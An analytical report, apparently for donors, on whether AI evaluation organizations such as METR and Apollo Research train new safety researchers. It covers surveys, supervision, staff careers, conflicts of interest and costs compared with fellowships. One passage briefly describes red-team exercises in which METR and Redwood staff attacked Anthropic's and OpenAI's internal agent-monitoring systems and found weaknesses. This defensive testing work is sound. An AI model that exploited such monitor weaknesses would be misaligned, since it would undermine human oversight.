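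The wording of the question also had a large effect. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second when respondents chose from a list of 34 influences, but 13th or 15th when they named influences without a list. Open Philanthropy warned readers to mostly ignore its high ranking, since respondents knew who was asking and may have credited it for other groups it funded. In a sample of 50 responses, about a fifth of respondents contradicted themselves by choosing a top influence from the list over one they had earlier put among the most important in their lives.

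A survey of former evaluators could easily have the same problem. If METR emailed its former staff to ask whether METR had helped their careers, most would probably say yes. A better survey would be run by someone else, ask former staff what had shaped their careers before mentioning METR, and include people who had left AI safety. It would also ask applicants METR had narrowly rejected what they did next, since their careers give some idea of what the staff would have done without the job.

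Respondents named the few things that had mattered most to them. Of the credit that the funder could assign, roughly 40% went to organizations, about 30% to conversations and other direct contact with particular people, 15% to written works, and 10% to local groups and online forums. A supervisor may therefore matter nearly as much to a junior evaluator as the organization. That would complicate a donor's decision, because a donor can fund an organization but can't easily tell which supervisor a new employee will have.

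Open Philanthropy repeated the exercise in 2023. Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, reports what 329 respondents listed, without prompting, among the top four influences on their careers. A few of the answers bear on training:

| Influence | Respondents who listed it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser | 66 | 20% |
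| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Redwood Research | 9 | 3% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

Seven of the nine people who listed Redwood Research credited one of its short courses rather than something else, such as a job there. This fits Hobbhahn's claim that Redwood was good for the field's supply of researchers, but suggests that the courses were the reason. The absence of METR and Apollo Research from the published list doesn't count against them, because the survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022.

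Bergal cautions that some respondents came to the survey through organizations that do this kind of training and outreach, and that they knew a funder of such work was asking. Bergal's team makes those grants, and the article is meant to persuade people to take up the work. Even so, the table is a reminder that most people discover AI safety well before they apply for a job in it. If a university group interests a student in AI safety, MATS trains her and an evaluation organization hires her, all three can say they brought her into the field, and a donor who added up their claims would count her three times.

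Bergal also collected career histories from people she considered successful. Neel Nanda recalled a year of three internships before his first permanent job. He thought the first, on AI safety theory, achieved almost nothing for the world, and that the second, at DeepMind, did not achieve much either. But the DeepMind internship taught him real skills and made safety research seem like a possible career. This is an example of unimportant research training someone well, but it is one person's memory, and Bergal says she picked the histories partly to make her case. Nanda also had strong alternatives, including a finance job he nearly accepted.

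### How much supervision there is to share

MATS interviewed people across AI safety twice, for the May 2024 report and again in late 2025. In the first round, yams and colleagues spoke to 31 people for between half an hour and two hours each. They tested the common claim that the field's main shortage was research leadership, and found that it applied mostly to medium-sized organizations, which often needed people skills more than research insight.

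By the second round, the shortage seemed more serious. MATS reported on 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders, and described the lack of senior supervisors as a major bottleneck for technical organizations. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls. Employers without time to supervise therefore hired people who needed little help and passed over promising juniors.

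The shortage may have grown between the two rounds, but the interviews don't measure change reliably. The interviewees were anonymous in the first round, and MATS doesn't say how many took part in both. The second report summarises one interviewer's impressions and doesn't give the number of interviewees who expressed each view. MATS also has an interest in concluding that employers can't train people themselves, since it runs a programme that supplies juniors with mentors, and both reports end by asking for donations.

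MATS's own numbers suggest that many researchers are willing to supervise someone for a short time. Between winter 2023–24 and 2026, the program grew from 20 mentors to roughly 100, while the number of fellows only rose from 63 to 120. Some mentors probably share a fellow. Supervising one fellow for three months is also a much smaller commitment than managing several employees, so not all of these mentors are potential managers for new evaluation organizations.

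*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships turn away most applicants yet still accept fewer people than they have room for. If mentors' time were the only limit, the programmes would fill every place. Some mentors seem to prefer supervising nobody to taking an applicant they have doubts about. If so, the shortage depends partly on how high mentors set their standard, and an organization willing to take a chance on applicants just below it could train people whom nobody else would.

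Good managers are valuable in this situation. In the discussion under the 2024 report, a co-author estimated that a manager lets an organization take on five to ten more research staff and accounts for about half of the team's output. By that estimate, a manager with a team of five is worth 2.5 researchers and one with a team of ten is worth five, if the organization can find the staff and couldn't have hired them without the manager. Many interviewees wanted roughly 50 more people to run experiments, ten to manage them, and one or two to supply new ideas.

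Managers are also easier to find outside the field than experienced safety researchers. yams and colleagues wrote that organizations often succeeded in hiring managers who had little background in AI safety. This partly supports Hobbhahn's argument that people who have managed staff elsewhere could mentor newcomers. A new evaluation organization could recruit an engineering manager from a software company without taking a supervisor away from METR. The manager could help juniors plan their work, write reliable code and finish on time. Somebody else would have to judge whether a test measured anything important, but that might take only a few hours a week.

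Organizations with fewer than ten staff usually wanted people who could run experiments. They began to feel a strong need for managers when they reached about 20. Most later evaluation organizations are that size or smaller. They can start hiring with only the founders as supervisors, but those that grow will soon compete with METR and Apollo Research for the same managers.

### What makes an employer trust a newcomer

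When supervisors are scarce, hiring the wrong person is a serious mistake. The managers whom MATS interviewed in late 2025 relied more on having worked with a candidate, or on a strong recommendation from a colleague they trusted, than on interviews, credentials or even publications. They found academic references of little use because professors tend to praise all their students.

A job in evaluations could provide this evidence better than a fellowship can. Some managers complained that a three-month project was too short to separate truly independent researchers from those who did well only under close supervision. An employer who has watched a junior researcher for a year should know the difference. Other managers wanted shorter trials, of about four weeks, so they could assess four or five times as many people. They were trying to identify people who could already do the work rather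 than teach people to do it.

The value of a reference also depends on who writes it. Most employers in the field would value a recommendation from a senior researcher at METR or Apollo Research, but they may not value one from the founder of a two-year-old organization unless the founder was already well known. Newer organizations may therefore give their junior staff the same experience but a weaker credential, at least for the first few years.

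Employers said very little about evaluation experience. The late-2025 interviews mention it once, in a passage about frontier developers. For many jobs building safety measures into products, these companies use their existing engineers, because outsiders can't learn their systems in advance. But they may consider former fellows for safety research if they have particular expertise, such as in evaluating language models, or are strongly committed to the mission. In the comments on the 2024 report, one of its authors guessed that fellows who worked on evaluations could become strong research engineers. Neither remark shows that employers prefer evaluators to people trained in interpretability or control.

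Two other groups asked employers what they wanted and got different answers. In BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, more than ten hiring managers said their main difficulty was finding people who could lead work independently from the start. They would accept a strong record from outside AI safety. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), which draws on replies from 38 leaders of organizations, is more encouraging. Several leaders thought that one to three years of relevant experience plus a course or fellowship could be enough for a job, except in technical AI research.

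That exception covers most of what evaluation organizations do, so the two sets of answers are compatible. A newcomer might get a job in operations or policy at an evaluation organization fairly soon, but would need more preparation to design its tests. Neither organization was writing for a neutral audience. 80,000 Hours wanted to encourage job seekers, and BlueDot Impact ended with an invitation to its own free course. The leaders of established organizations may also have described their ideal applicant and later hired someone less experienced.

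Taken at face value, these answers support training at a new organization. If every employer wants people who can already work alone, somebody has to employ beginners while they learn. But a new organization has the same reasons as the others to avoid beginners. It has few supervisors, little time to prove itself to donors, and no guarantee that the people it trains will stay. Unless a funder asks for junior posts and pays for the supervision, the new organization will probably advertise for experienced people too.

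### Junior work that AI can do

In early 2024, employers had plenty of work for juniors. They most wanted the people whom yams and colleagues called Iterators, who run experiments quickly and learn from each result. Even an inexperienced Iterator could contribute a lot to a team with many experiments waiting. Someone with proven technical ability could become useful fairly soon, although a recruit from outside the field might need six months or more of preparation. This profile is close to the usual picture of a junior evaluator.

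Employers reported less demand for Connectors, who develop new research directions. Connectors need a long time to learn the field, and small organizations usually have a founder with ideas already. One reader objected that asking existing organizations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The same objection applies to existing organizations' opinions of new ones, since an employer with a long list of experiments will ask for more staff to run them even if the field would gain more from a separate team.

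In late 2025, employers still preferred Iterators but did not expect that to last. They told MATS that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical work because AI would do more of it. Most of the technical organizations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. In the 2024 interviews, predictions about future needs had shown no consistent pattern.

The managers had already seen some of the change, as teams at some frontier developers were moving towards AI agents that write entire software features by themselves. Senior engineers got much more out of these agents because they could recognize a bad design and tell the agent how to fix it. Juniors often accepted whatever the agents produced, and the team later had to rewrite the code. AI therefore raised the standard for new employees, at least in software engineering.

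Evaluation work has some of the same features. METR found AI much better at coding, which is usually a beginner's first task, than at designing evaluations. A junior who had simply passed along the credulous AI analysis of the Hugging Face attack would have added nothing.

Nobody has checked how accurate such predictions are. When a reader asked whether the 2024 report's forecasts had come true, the later report's author replied that MATS had not formally assessed them. The reader also worried that people might train for the new roles and then find no jobs. One commenter on Bergal's article expected faster change than the managers did, guessing that half of the people who began serious AI safety work in the following year would always be behind the best AI systems in research ability. Another replied that newcomers can also use the models to learn faster and don't need five years of research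 experience to contribute.

Employers wanted people with research taste, meaning the judgement to pick promising questions and to know when to stop. According to yams and colleagues, Iterators develop it by running many experiments and discussing the results with others in the field. If AI runs the experiments, as forecast, juniors may get less of this practice, a problem that employers did not resolve. Juniors could also learn faster, because someone with ten agents can see the results of ten ideas in the time it once took to test one. That would depend on a supervisor making them predict the results and explain the surprises.

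Employers expect to want fewer people who mainly carry out experiments two to five years after the interviews, which is late 2027 to late 2030. A junior who joins an evaluation organization in January 2027 and stays for two years will look for their next job within that period. Two years of running other people's tests may be worth little by then, so juniors should have a better chance if they have had to choose what to measure and find the mistakes in an agent's work.

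## Where evaluation staff came from and where they went

Unlike surveys, career records don't require people to judge how much an employer helped them. A staff page or public profile often lists a person's earlier jobs, and sometimes their next one. It doesn't show what the person would have done without the job, which remains a guess, so these records can narrow the estimate of how many researchers evaluation organizations added to the field but can't settle it.

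### A count of 81 people

This rough count uses public pages from 2023 to 2026. In late November 2026, METR listed 27 technical staff, not including its leaders and policy staff. Another copy of the page from the same week has two fewer names, so the total is approximate. At least nine former employees still had their own pages on the site: Daniel Ziegler, Josh Clymer, Daniel Filan, Michael Chen, Maksym Taran, Mark Ballew, Aaron Ho, Ted Suzman and Josh Jacobson.

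Apollo Research named eight starting members in 2023. By July 2026, its *About* page listed 36 staff, including three of the original eight. For the later organizations, the count includes only four founders: Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce, Miles Brundage of AVERI, and Quentin Feuillade-Montixi of PRISM Eval, a company that built an automated system for red-teaming models.

| Group | People | Clear full-time technical safety job before | Other safety experience | No safety work mentioned | Unknown |
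|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR technical staff, November 2026 | 27 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Former METR staff with a page | 9 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Apollo Research's starting team, 2023 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Other Apollo Research staff, July 2026 | 33 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| Founders of later organizations | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 81 | 6 | 14 | 4 | 57 |

"Other safety experience" covers fellowships, part-time research, grantmaking, policy and operations. Of the 24 people whose backgrounds are known, 20 had some safety experience when they were hired or founded their organization. But people who have been in the field for years leave more public traces than newcomers, so the 57 people whose backgrounds are unknown probably include a larger share of newcomers. Among all 81 people, the share with earlier safety experience could be from 25% to 95%.

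The four people with no safety work in their profiles all joined METR. METR may have brought them into AI safety, but three were already experienced engineers and the fourth was an experienced economist. Thomas Broadley had spent four and a half years as a web developer at an online wholesale marketplace (METR, *Thomas Broadley*). Taran had worked on GitHub's coding assistant and on a programming tool at Google, and Ballew has more than 15 years' experience running computer systems. Tom Cunningham was an economist and data scientist at Facebook, Twitter and OpenAI, according to his page in a staff directory (The Org, *Tom Cunningham*).

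The biggest gap is Apollo Research's newer staff. A public list estimated that Apollo had 19 staff in September 2025. If that was right, at least 17 people joined in the next ten months. Some may well have been juniors, though Apollo's earlier remarks suggest that it preferred experienced people. Apollo Research (2024) reported hiring five full-time staff in six months, and counted it as a good sign that its first choices had all accepted and that its applicants were becoming more senior.

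Founders are a poor sample of the later organizations' staff because they are the least likely to need a first job. The count doesn't measure how many junior staff those organizations hired.

### Barnes and a commenter count METR's staff

In a 2026 online discussion, Beth Barnes denied that METR had used up much of the field's experienced talent. She thought only two or three current employees had worked full-time in technical AI safety before joining. She said she tracked this when hiring because she didn't want to pull people away from other good work.

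A commenter recognized about half the names on METR's staff list as people who had been around AI safety for four to eight years. The commenter named 14 of them, including Barnes, and thought they would probably be doing related work if METR did not exist.

The commenter had counted Hjalmar Wijk, Nikola Jurkovic and Megan Kinniment as people METR had drawn from the field, but Barnes disagreed in each case. Wijk had held summer fellowships in 2019 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Humanity Institute, two early centres of research on AI risk. But METR hired him partway through a doctorate in theoretical computer science, and Barnes believed he had never had a full-time safety job. Jurkovic had worked on safety projects as a student at Harvard, and METR hired him straight after his first degree. Kinniment had spent time at two research institutes but, as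 far as Barnes knew, had not held a full-time safety job either.

She did count Lawrence Chan, who had worked at Redwood Research and ARC. She also counted herself and Daniel Filan, although she thought neither was a central example. She accepted that Ajeya Cotra's years of AI grantmaking could count. Her clearest case was David Rein, whom the commenter had missed. She was unsure about Thomas Kwa. In his own profile, Kwa lists a team at MIRI and then several alignment projects before METR, but he doesn't say whether he did either full-time.

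Barnes narrowed the claim in her original comment and called the earlier wording an overstatement, and the commenter agreed. Barnes still believed that METR had not much reduced the supply of technical safety researchers. By comparison, she could name from memory 30 people at Anthropic with several years of technical safety experience, though she expected to be wrong about roughly two. Another participant agreed and called Anthropic's effect on the supply massive. Someone else ranked METR and Apollo Research just behind the frontier developers as places where people in the field had gone to work. Barnes replied that the British institute was much larger.

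### What each definition measures

METR had about 35 staff in the summer of 2026. By Barnes's definition, about three came from the field's existing workforce, so up to 32 could be additions to the field, as researchers or in other roles. By the commenter's definition, 15 people, including Rein, had earlier ties, which leaves at most 20 additions.

Barnes's definition is a good way to find out whether METR took staff from other safety employers, which affects O (the safety work given up elsewhere) in the earlier sum. The commenter's definition is closer to what a donor needs to estimate N, the number of added researchers. Jurkovic, for example, left no safety employer short of staff when he joined METR, but a student already spending his time on AI safety projects has a good chance of entering the field anyway.

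Earlier ties don't guarantee that someone will enter the field either, since many people complete a summer fellowship and then do something else. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose that METR added none of the three people with previous jobs, that the other 12 with earlier ties each had an 80% chance of working in AI safety without METR, and that the remaining 20 each had a 30% chance. METR would then have added 12 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.7 = 16.4 people. If the 20 had a 60% chance instead, the total would be 10.4. Both results are well below the 32 that Barnes's definition would allow.

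Barnes also said that more than one of the people on the commenter's list had few other options when METR hired them. She compared their situation to having health problems or being tied to a place where other jobs were hard to take. An outsider with only a staff page could not know about these limits, and a long history in AI safety would be a misleading guide to what such a person would have done if METR had not hired them.

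Two of the disputed cases are also the best individual evidence that METR developed its staff. Wijk became its chief scientist. Kinniment leads benchmark creation, according to METR's *Megan Kinniment*, and has also led its work on monitoring AI agents. She had not held a full-time research job before she came to evaluations, and she now helps train others as a mentor, as MATS's *Megan Kinniment* shows. But Wijk and Kinniment were both promising before METR hired them, and Kinniment joined while the project was still part of ARC. Early employees of a growing organization can also rise quickly because its senior posts are still empty.

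### Apollo Research began at a fellowship

Apollo Research's founders did much of their training before founding the organization. Marius Hobbhahn took part in the MATS fellowship in the winter of 2022–23, while finishing a doctorate in machine learning. In his online CV, he also lists a part-time research post at Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI, until April 2023. He started Apollo the following month.

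He said in a testimonial for MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security* that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He thinks that founders need to know and trust each other, and that it is hard to find people who share a research plan and are also pleasant to work with. At MATS, the future founders could watch each other's research progress without committing to anything.

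Apollo Research reported in a 2023 funding request, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, that all six of its technical staff had relevant experience in alignment research. Lee Sharkey, for instance, had been a research engineer at Conjecture, another AI safety company, where he studied how to separate the overlapping concepts inside a neural network.

Apollo's first employees had therefore been trained by others, so its own value as a training ground depends on what they learned after joining and on the staff it hired later. MATS can fairly claim some credit for Apollo itself, but a testimonial on a recruitment page is not a neutral source, and Hobbhahn might have met the same people elsewhere.

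People often move between fellowships and evaluators. MATS lists METR, Apollo Research, the British institute and Harmony Intelligence among the employers of its alumni. Joseph Bloom, a former fellow, leads the institute's team on model transparency. If an evaluator hires mostly former fellows, its staff learned some of their skills before they arrived.

Feuillade-Montixi's career is the clearest documented example of someone moving from an early evaluation organization to a newer one. He joined MATS with no academic background, then worked as a contractor for METR, testing GPT-4 before its release, and later co-founded PRISM Eval. He presented PRISM Eval's red-teaming system at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025 and has since started another company, WeaveMind. The contract work may have prepared him to found an evaluation company, though he credits MATS with changing his life and mentions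 METR only as a job he held. This is also a single case, which MATS chose to publish.

### How long people stayed

Three of Apollo Research's eight original staff members were still there after about three years: Hobbhahn, operations chief Chris Akin, and researcher Jérémy Scheurer. Beren Millidge left within months, on good terms and for another opportunity, according to Apollo. Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Mikita Balesni were no longer on the staff page by July 2026.

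In a 2023 recruitment notice, Apollo Research named Balesni and Scheurer as leaders of its evaluation work, with guidance from Hobbhahn. Bushnaq and Braun led interpretability with guidance from Sharkey. Two of the three people on the evaluation side were still at Apollo in 2026, but none of the three on the interpretability side were. Six people are too few to say much about which kind of researcher stays, but the departures were concentrated in interpretability, which was one part of Apollo's original plan.

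METR's records rarely give both a start and an end date for staff. Emma Abele started working with Barnes in March 2023, became executive director in April 2024 and went on leave in February 2025. Her METR page now lists her as an adviser and board member. Filan's stay was much shorter. Barnes described him as a very recent recruit in the 2026 discussion, METR still listed him in February, and he had left by June. Clymer was on the staff in October 2024, according to an older version of his METR profile, but the months he joined and left are not public.

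Among current staff, Kinniment has been at METR for at least nearly three years, and Broadley since 2024 or earlier. Cunningham joined in October 2025. An average of these stays would mean little, because some are ongoing and people who left quickly are the easiest to miss. Apollo's staff page covers only current employees, so someone who joined in 2024 and left in 2025 would appear in neither of its lists. METR keeps pages for some former staff, which makes its departures easier to find but is not evidence that they are more common.

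### Where the leavers went

None of METR's nine pages for former staff lists the person's next employer. The pages for Ho and Suzman give only a name and a former job title. Chan has also left METR, since a journalist described him in July 2026 as a former researcher there. These ten people and the five missing members of Apollo's starting team bring the number known to have left one of the two organizations to 15.

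Two of the 15 have a recorded next employer. Sharkey is now a principal investigator at Goodfire, the interpretability company, according to MATS's *Lee Sharkey*. Barnes listed Daniel Ziegler among the experienced safety people at Anthropic. Ziegler had spent three years at OpenAI and two at Redwood Research before he led METR's research on agents. He did not get his start in AI safety at METR, so his move to Anthropic is a loss of experience and is little evidence of what happens to juniors.

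The retention rate could be anywhere from 13%, if only the two men still do safety work, to 100%, if everyone does. MATS has reported that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety. The people who left METR and Apollo may have done just as well, but these records don't show whether they did.

Even Sharkey's case is debatable. In an online dispute about conflicts of interest in AI safety, a critic grouped Goodfire with OpenAI and Anthropic as a company that builds more capable AI. A defender replied that interpretability could make systems both better and safer, and that people should judge Goodfire by its research. Someone in the discussion also mentioned two unnamed Apollo co-founders who had gone to Goodfire. If that is right, one of the four members of Apollo's starting team whose destinations are unknown also went there.

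Jay Bailey is the only person in this small set who left the British institute. He had been a MATS fellow before evaluating leading models there, and MATS's site now lists him under Arcadia Impact. The set includes no documented next job for any non-founding employee of a later organization.

### From the developers to METR

Journalists followed moves in the opposite direction much more closely. In September 2026, Josh Engels announced that he had left Google DeepMind's safety team three weeks earlier to join METR. The Indian Express's *‘We need more time’* (2026) reported that he had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI and chosen METR because of "how high I think the stakes are". At METR he planned to study where misalignment comes from during training and whether current methods for reducing it are good enough. MATS's *Joshua Engels (Josh)* records that he did a doctorate in interpretability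 before joining DeepMind.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that he would soon join METR, which had added him to its technical staff by November. He believed that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing, and he wanted to show that independent checks were possible. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) described Benton's departure as part of a growing list of exits by researchers worried about safety or governance.

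| Person | Documented move | When |
|---|---|---|
| Quentin Feuillade-Montixi | METR contractor to PRISM Eval, later WeaveMind | From 2023 |
| Emma Abele | METR executive director to leave, then adviser and board member | February 2025 |
| Tom Cunningham | OpenAI to METR | Late 2025 |
| Josh Engels | Google DeepMind to METR | August 2026 |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic to METR | Autumn 2026 |
| Daniel Ziegler | METR to Anthropic | Unknown |
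| Lee Sharkey | Apollo Research to Goodfire | Unknown |
| Jay Bailey | British institute to Arcadia Impact | Unknown |

The table contains three moves from a frontier developer to METR and one the other way. These counts don't show whether METR gains more people from developers than it loses to them, because nine of its ten known leavers have no recorded destination. A researcher who resigns from a famous company with a public warning is also more likely to make the news than one who quietly takes a job there.

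Engels and Benton were already safety researchers, so METR did not add them to the field, but it gained two experienced people when it was short of staff. How much their departure hurts the safety teams they left depends on who replaces them. According to Benton, many safety researchers at the companies fear that if they stop, less conscientious people will take their places. That would make the developer's safety work worse, but if the replacements are equally good, the field loses little. Engels and Benton could also supervise juniors at METR, which might matter more for training than any single junior post, but METR hired them to do research and neither has said he will train anyone.

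### Whether a move to a developer counts as a success

People can count the same career moves differently depending on which safety work they value. Suppose ten people leave an evaluation organization. Five join other independent safety groups, four join safety teams at frontier developers, and one joins a developer to make models more capable. A donor who values all safety work equally would count nine successes. A donor who wants independent evaluators would count five. Someone who believes that developers' safety teams mainly help them release dangerous models would subtract the five people who went to developers from the five who joined independent groups, and get zero.

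The argument for the higher number is that developers build the models and make the decisions. A safety researcher who works at one can see systems that outsiders can't and may be able to change how the company trains them. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, adds that staff can put pressure on their employers by objecting loudly, and sometimes by resigning in public. He thinks this works partly because companies fear that their employees will decide they are working for the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and recruit talent.

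Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, disagrees about where such people should work. His open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), published in October, was addressed to researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. He acknowledged real reasons to stay, above all the companies' much greater information and resources, and wrote that he wasn't judging those who stayed. But he thought the companies' safety efforts weren't slowing a dangerous race enough, because they sometimes conflicted with the main goal of making the next model easier to release.

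Bengio also wrote that he used to believe what he needed to believe to continue work he loved. He quoted Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, on colleagues who accepted the race as inevitable and kept their heads down. If a job changes what people are willing to believe, a skilled evaluator who joins a developer could gradually stop using those skills to challenge the company. Bengio offers this mainly as a lesson from his own life, and the effect would be hard to measure in other people.

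Bengio has an interest in the answer because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He wrote that LawZero and similar groups were short of time and of people like his readers. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work. His argument doesn't depend on LawZero, but his letter is partly recruitment, as was Hobbhahn's 2023 praise of new organizations.

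The advantage of working inside a developer also depends on how much outsiders can see. METR staff have sometimes worked inside a developer without joining it. In March 2026, one spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. In a similar exercise that METR reported in October, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring system. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. If outsiders can get that kind of access regularly, a researcher gives up less by staying independent.

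So far, independent evaluators get access only when a company agrees. A reader of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) pointed to a footnote where METR acknowledged that companies could silently drop out at any time. METR had also set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions and held back from unflattering claims to protect its working relationships. The reader concluded that evaluators needed the relationship more than the companies needed the evaluation. Independent staff may be valuable but have less influence than one would expect from their head count.

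People also keep changing employers. Ziegler worked for a developer, then for two independent organizations, and then apparently for another developer. Benton brought inside knowledge to METR that METR could hardly have taught him. A survey taken on a single day could count either man as a success or a loss, depending on the year. A donor would therefore learn more from how people divided their time over a decade than from their latest employer.

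### Shares, friends and former colleagues

Movement in either direction can create a conflict of interest. An evaluator may own shares in a former employer, hope to work for a company they evaluate, or have to judge the work of friends. Barnes came from OpenAI. When she left, she signed an agreement that included a promise not to disparage the company, although she later learned it was probably unenforceable. She has said she sold all her OpenAI shares to reduce any real or apparent conflict with METR's work.

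Shares matter because a bad safety finding could make them worth less. One Anthropic employee, whose job includes work on Claude's character, wrote that they try to stay financially comfortable with leaving the company or with its shares losing value, but acknowledged that their incentives might still be distorted. A critic asked why someone in that position should accept shares at all, since they would lose huge sums if their own assessment suggested that further training was unsafe. One answer is that paying safety staff much less than other staff would push good researchers who care about money towards making AI more capable. That explains why a company would offer shares, but staff who hold them still have a conflict of interest.

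METR says its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose any that remain in its reports on companies. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. Benton's arrival tests this policy. He left Anthropic around 28 August, and METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. His knowledge of the company would have been useful to the reviewers, but taking part would have meant judging his former team's recent work. Disclosing his involvement would let readers decide how much weight to give such a review. Excluding him would avoid the conflict, but the reviewers would lose his knowledge.

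Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets a firmer rule for individuals, barring anyone with a financial interest in a company from working on Apollo's evaluations of it. But Apollo generally charges its clients, including developers, a fair market price, whereas METR takes no money from AI companies. Apollo refuses payment that depends on the result, as well as grants or investments from companies whose models it tests, but it still needs customers.

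Personal ties are harder to regulate. In the dispute that touched on Goodfire, the critic argued that people who choose to live and work together are more likely to share a view, so outsiders should treat these ties as evidence. The defender preferred to judge people by their actions, and warned against suspecting an organization because of where its founders later worked. A shared employer is evidence of bias in any particular review, but only weak evidence, and in a field this small, barring everyone with a former colleague at the company being evaluated would leave few experienced evaluators.

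Junior staff have their own conflict of interest, because many will soon need another job. An evaluator who hopes to work at Anthropic in a year has a reason to avoid annoying Anthropic now, even if they own no shares in it. Apollo's published norms cover financial interests but don't mention job applications. An organization could require staff to report job talks with a company and take them off evaluations of that company until the talks end. The better an evaluation organization is at preparing people for jobs at developers, the more often it would have to apply this rule.

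## How employment compares with fellowships in cost and added researchers

A donor who wants more safety researchers could fund fellowship places instead of a new employer. An organization that seeks funding on the grounds that it trains researchers therefore has to produce more added researchers per dollar than a programme such as MATS, or better ones. This is difficult because fellowships cost far less per person. A month of employment costs a little over twice as much as a month of fellowship, and a job lasts much longer.

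### What a place and a post cost

MATS told donors that each additional fellow would cost $35,000 in summer 2025, according to Kidd. For the 2026 programmes, Kidd gave a figure of $40,800. MATS says a place in summer 2026 came with a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, which leaves $13,800 for housing, meals, travel and a research manager. Kidd's figure is the marginal cost of adding one fellow. The average cost must be higher because it also includes permanent staff and selecting applicants.

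Fellowship costs are also rising. For the 12-week programme that starts in January 2027, MATS offers fellows $6,400 a month, plus up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical tracks. A fellow who used the whole computing allowance would cost about $62,000 before housing.

Transluce, a later evaluation organization, spent $1,695,493 between 29 May and 31 December 2024 and had seven employees, according to data from its first tax filing on Siviq, a website with tax data on American nonprofits. That is about $34,000 per employee per month, or $408,000 a year, if all seven were there from the first day. They probably weren't, and an average of five employees would raise the monthly figure to about $48,000. On the other hand, the total includes some startup costs. Pay and benefits made up 47% of spending and information technology 28%. AVERI's target of $13 million for 14 staff over two years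 is similar, at about $38,700 per person per month.

A donor could instead pay an existing evaluation organization to hire one more junior researcher. METR's research assistants earned $108,000 a year at the end of 2023. At Transluce's 2024 rates, payroll taxes and benefits would add 10% of salary and computing would add $116,000, for a total of about $235,000 a year. This leaves out the supervisor's time, and METR now pays much higher salaries.

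The table below assumes that a job lasts two years and that 80% of people stay in safety work afterwards. MATS reports that rate for its older alumni, but applying it to jobs is only an assumption, because the known careers of people who left METR and Apollo Research are consistent with any rate from 13% to 100%.

| Form of training | Cost per person | Cost per person-month | Cost per person still in safety work |
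|---|---|---|---|
| MATS place, marginal cost, 12 weeks | $40,800 | $14,800 | $51,000 |
| MATS place, if the average cost is double | $81,600 | $29,600 | $102,000 |
| Extra junior at an existing evaluator, two years | $470,000 | $19,600 | $587,000 |
| Average post at Transluce, two years | $816,000 | $34,000 | $1,020,000 |
| Average post at AVERI as planned, two years | $929,000 | $38,700 | $1,161,000 |

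These figures understate the fellowship's cost relative to employment because MATS mentors are volunteers, whereas an evaluation organization pays its senior staff. If a mentor spends three hours a week on each fellow, and an hour is worth $200 (the rate for the researcher in the earlier example, whose work was worth $400,000 a year), mentoring adds $7,200 over 12 weeks. That brings the cost of a place to $48,000 and the cost per person still in safety work to $60,000.

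An employee also spends most of those two years doing research, so the full $816,000 is a training cost only if the research is worthless. For a job at Transluce to match the fellowship's $60,000, its findings would have to be worth $768,000, or 94% of what it cost. A good research organization might well achieve that, but the research alone would then justify nearly all of the cost. Fellows also do research, and Kidd counted 446 alumni and more than 120 papers in three and a half years.

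AI Safety Camp, where small teams work with a mentor for a few weeks, is cheaper still. Its organizers estimated its cost at $600 to $3,000 per participant and $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. They commissioned Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which found that 5–10% of participants plausibly become safety researchers. The organizers' range pairs the lowest cost with the lowest success rate and the highest cost with the highest rate. The opposite pairings give a wider range of $6,000 to $60,000. Arb was trying to count only people who would not otherwise have joined the field, a stricter test than MATS's 80%, which includes everyone who stayed. It also looked up the careers of 101 participants instead of relying only on what people reported, but it still had to guess which of them would have joined anyway.

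### What the extra time buys

Most MATS fellows work on their own project. According to MATS, they settle its scope with a mentor in the early weeks, then check in regularly with the mentor and a research manager. They write a research plan and present a poster at the end. MATS told donors that the programme also provides seminars, an office and introductions to other researchers. Ten weeks is enough time to finish something and earn a reference, but probably not enough to learn from several failures. Fellows in the winter of 2023–24 thought their research taste had improved by an average of 1.35 points out of ten. Such self-ratings are rough, though one would expect a modest gain from such a short programme.

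Someone who stays in a job for two years could take several projects from a vague question to a published result, and find out whether anyone used the results. A team gives juniors more people to learn from, and a supervisor who has worked with them for two years can write a more informative reference. A steady salary also helps people who can't leave a job for a programme that ends after 12 weeks.

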